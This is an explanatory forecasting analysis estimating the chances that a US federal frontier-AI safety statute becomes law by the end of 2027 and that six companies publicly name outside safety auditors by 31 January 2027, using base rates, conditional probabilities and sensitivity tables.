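The two forecasts below combine these methods to answer questions that were open in early December 2026. The first question is whether a federal statute placing safety duties on frontier developers will be signed before 1 January 2028. The second is whether all six companies that signed the White House accord will have publicly named an outside safety auditor by 31 January 2027. Every probability below is a judgment unless it comes from a named forecasting site. The reasoning is included so that readers who disagree can substitute their own numbers.

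### A federal statute by the end of 2027

The criteria come first:

- A bill must become federal law by 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 31 December 2027. A law that President Trump leaves unsigned counts, and so does one that Congress passes over his veto.
- The law must make private developers do something about the safety of their most capable models, such as publish and follow a safety framework, submit to tests or audits, or report incidents. These duties may begin after the deadline.
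- A law that orders an agency to impose such duties by a fixed date counts. A law that merely allows the agency to do so doesn't.
- Rules for one product or audience, chip export controls, preemption without duties, and conditions that apply only to government contractors don't count. Nor do executive orders, agency rules under existing law or research funding.
- The text on Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation, settles the question.

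The clause on contractors is there because a defense bill could easily set safety conditions for AI that the Pentagon buys. The exact deadline could matter too. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, and Congress completed its override on 1 January 2021. If a bill followed the same timing in 2027, it would become law on 1 January 2028, a day after the deadline.

The base rate for a single bill is a poor starting point, because any of several bills could make the answer yes. At the earlier blended estimate of 1.2% for a bill restricting AI developers, twenty independent bills would have a 21% chance of producing at least one law. But the frontier bills are mostly rival versions of the same policy, so they will tend to succeed or fail together.

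Counting years avoids this problem. Congress passed no qualifying law from 2023 through 2025, and none in 2026 by early December. The cautious formula for small samples gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%, for the next year. That formula starts from a neutral 50% and gives it the weight of two cases. Giving it the weight of one case lowers the estimate to (0 + 0.5) / (4 + 1), or 10%.

Crowd forecasts from before the midterms fall in roughly the same range. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35% chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks before 20 January 2029. At a constant hazard, that implies about 13% for the 13 months to the end of 2027. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) showed a 10% chance of a government veto over frontier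 AI before 2028. A veto is much stronger than a reporting duty, so the forecast for any safety duty should be higher.

### Multiplying through Congress

The chambers can act in either order, but the arithmetic is easiest with the House first.

| Stage | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes a qualifying bill in time | 60% | Democrats won't need Republican votes, but they have to settle how much state law to displace |
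| The Senate passes the same text, if the House has | 40% | Democrats will need about four Republicans and several days of floor time |
| Trump signs, if both have passed it | 50% | A bill with Republican votes has probably moved towards his position, but he prefers voluntary measures |

The product is 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 12%.

Trump has opposed federal legislation, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The forecast is still as high as 50% because it applies only if a bill has already passed the Senate, and some of the Republicans the bill needs would hold back until they had a sign that Trump would accept it.

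Democrats may also ask for more than those Republicans will agree to. In a 19 November letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI altogether, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*.

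### Adding the must-pass route

Congress could also attach safety duties to a must-pass bill, most likely the defense bill due at the end of 2027. An 8% chance seems reasonable, since such a measure would still need support from the president and both parties. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.08) = 1 − 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.19

The two routes, a separate bill and the defense bill, aren't independent, because Trump has to accept the law on either one. If a separate bill fails because he won't sign it, negotiators will probably keep the same duties out of the defense bill.

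A better calculation makes his position explicit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Trump will accept a law with safety duties in time. The accord he signed leaves room for binding rules later, but he has shown little interest in them so far. If he accepts, a separate bill has a 40% chance and the must-pass route 27%. If he refuses, neither has any realistic chance. These inputs reproduce the 12% (0.30 × 0.40) and the 8% (0.30 × 0.27), but the combined chance is now

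0.30 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.73) = 0.17

The failure of a separate bill would also be evidence that Trump would not accept such a law. It would lower the chance that he accepts one from 30% to about 20%, and the chance of the must-pass route from 8% to 5.5%.

### The newest events

These estimates already include the election result, so only later news should change them. Hickenlooper's letter asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation. Van Hollen replied within days. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that he promised to move bipartisan bills, including one that would require leading AI companies to undergo independent evaluation. The majority leader controls floor time, so it is mildly encouraging that the candidates are competing over AI. But candidates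 for such posts promise a lot, and neither can supply Republican votes. Together, these points justify multiplying the odds by about 1.1.

The new dates for the White House accord, however, make a law slightly less likely, because Trump has less reason to accept one if the voluntary scheme seems to be working. A multiplier of 0.95 is reasonable.

The other news does not justify changing the forecast. Newsweek reports that two House Democrats and a Republican are launching a caucus on AI safety, but members can form a caucus without committing to any bill. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails, but the poll adds little to earlier ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, repeated positions they had taken before. Amodei expects "an intense time for AI legislation", while Massie doubts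 that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

The odds therefore rise from 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205 to 0.205 × 1.1 × 0.95 = 0.214, a probability of just under 18%. The inputs are too rough to distinguish 17% from 18%, so the forecast stays at 17%.

### How far the answer moves

The most uncertain inputs are Trump's position and the chance of a separate bill if he accepts one. The table varies both and keeps the chance of the must-pass route at 27% if he accepts.

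| Chance that Trump accepts a law | Separate bill 20% | Separate bill 40% | Separate bill 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 30% | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| 60% | 25% | 34% | 42% |

Halving or doubling the estimated chance that Trump accepts changes the forecast from 17% to 8% or 34%, a fair range for people who know the same facts but judge his intentions differently. Changing the estimate for Congress by 20 points in either direction moves the forecast by only four or five points. An extra hour of research is therefore better spent on the White House's intentions than on counting Senate votes.

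### Signs to watch

The last column shows roughly where the forecast should go if the sign appears and nothing else has changed.

| Date | Sign | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Congress finishes this year's defense bill without frontier duties | 16% |
| January 2027 | Sponsors reintroduce a frontier bill with at least four Republican senators | 24% |
| Mid-February 2027 | The White House proposes a law with safety duties | 39% |
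| Mid-February 2027 | The White House says the accord makes a law unnecessary | 13% |
| Start of the August 2027 recess | Neither chamber has voted on a frontier bill | 8% |
| Autumn 2027 | One chamber's defense bill contains frontier duties, and Trump hasn't objected | 40% |
| Mid-December 2027 | The final defense bill contains none, and no other bill is close | 1% |

The February date comes from *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force is the administration's AI task force, and 120 days from the report's date, 16 October, is 13 February. The same changes would apply if the White House announced its position earlier or later.

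If neither chamber has voted by the August recess, Hashim's forecast of a strong law in the first months of 2027 will have been wrong, and most of the remaining 8% probability will come from the chance that a law passes as part of the defense bill.

### Six companies and their auditors

The other question concerns Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It resolves yes if, by 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 31 January 2027, the public can learn the names of all six companies' outside safety auditors from the companies, the auditors or the White House. An anonymous leak doesn't count. Each company must have hired its auditor to check the safety of its models under the accord, and must not control it. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's work, but it would count only if Anthropic, METR or the White House said that it was Anthropic's auditor under the accord.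 Several companies may use the same auditor.

The deadline falls on a Sunday, so a company that waits for the next working day would miss it.

The commitments the White House announced in December don't include publishing the auditor's name, judging by the quotations in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the White House described the measures as ones the companies "will aim" to meet. In the Reuters report, that phrase applies only to the board committee's meeting, so hiring an auditor is the firmer promise.

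Each company needs to hire an auditor and then let the public know who it is. A 95% chance of hiring by the end of January seems right. That is well above the 69% base rate for dated promises, because a signed contract is enough and the question allows an extra month. If a company has hired an auditor, the chance that the name is public by the deadline might be 84%. Reporters will ask for it and a refusal would look odd, but the company has no duty to answer. The chance for each company is then 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80%. If all six acted independently, the chance that every one of them would do it is

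0.8⁶ = 0.26

### Why 26% is too low

The six companies face the same pressure at the same time. They agreed to the dates at one meeting, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the White House asks for names, it will probably ask all six. Once four or five have answered, reporters will press the others to answer.

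A simple model has two situations. In one, the White House or the companies together make it clear that they expect public names, and each company then has a 95% chance of meeting the deadline. In the other, each company decides alone and has a 65% chance. If the two situations are equally likely, the average company still has an 80% chance. The chance for all six is

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ = 0.368 + 0.038 = 0.41

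The even split reflects conflicting evidence. Stan reports that the White House published the commitments on X the same evening, which suggests that it wants visible results. But in August it kept its framework for reviewing models private.

| Chance that someone sets a public expectation | 45% per company otherwise | 65% otherwise | 85% otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 24% | 47% |
| 50% | 37% | 41% | 56% |
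| 75% | 55% | 57% | 65% |

The range is wide, from 19% to 65%, and about 40% is a reasonable forecast. The model's answer is also sensitive to the 95% input, because the formula raises it to the sixth power. Lowering that input to 90% would cut the answer from 41% to 30%.

The first real evidence will come around New Year. If the White House announces that all six have hired auditors but gives no names, the chance of a shared expectation might fall from 50% to 20%, and the forecast would drop to 21%. If it publishes a list of all six, the question is settled. A partial list would be harder to interpret, because the companies left out might be late or have refused to be named.

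### Hiring, naming and changing something

If this question resolves yes, we would learn little about whether the audits matter. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and Faisal notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the companies' new controls must monitor. Three questions that could share the headline "AI companies accept outside audits" therefore need very different forecasts.

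| Event by 31 January 2027 | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six have hired an auditor | 85% | They promised to do it a month earlier, and a contract is enough |
| The public knows all six auditors' names | 40% | The companies can keep the promise without naming anyone |
| All six have agreed that a bad audit will stop a release | Under 1% | The accord doesn't ask for it, and a veto could be very costly |

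The 85% is higher than 0.95⁶ (74%) because the companies also share the pressure to hire. This forecast is the hardest of the three to check, since a company could claim to have an auditor without showing a contract.

An auditor could influence a company without a veto, for example by reporting a problem to the board. There may be a 20% chance that at least one of the six publicly changes a safeguard or delays a release by the end of 2027 and credits its accord auditor. Only one company has to act, and it has almost 13 months to do so, but it also has to admit that the auditor found something.

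### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to multiply too many cautious estimates. A forecaster could split a separate bill's path into seven steps: reintroduction (90%), House committee (80%), House floor (80%), Senate committee (70%), 60 Senate votes (50%), agreement on one text (80%) and signature (50%). Each number looks defensible, but the product is 8% instead of 12%. Some of the later figures are probably too low. For example, the chance of agreement on one text should be above 80% once a bill has won 60 Senate votes, because its sponsors will usually have consulted the House first.

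Forecasters also ignore other routes to the same outcome. Leaving out the defense bill would lower the forecast for a statute from 17% to 12%. In the auditor question, someone who watches only the companies' websites could miss names that the White House or an auditor publishes.

The last mistake is to treat an announcement as adoption. Van Hollen's plan could easily produce a headline about mandatory evaluations for AI companies, but he had not yet won the post he sought, and no chamber had voted on a bill. The December statement that six companies will hire auditors is only a promise. It doesn't justify marking the auditor question yes, because a yes requires auditors to be hired and named.
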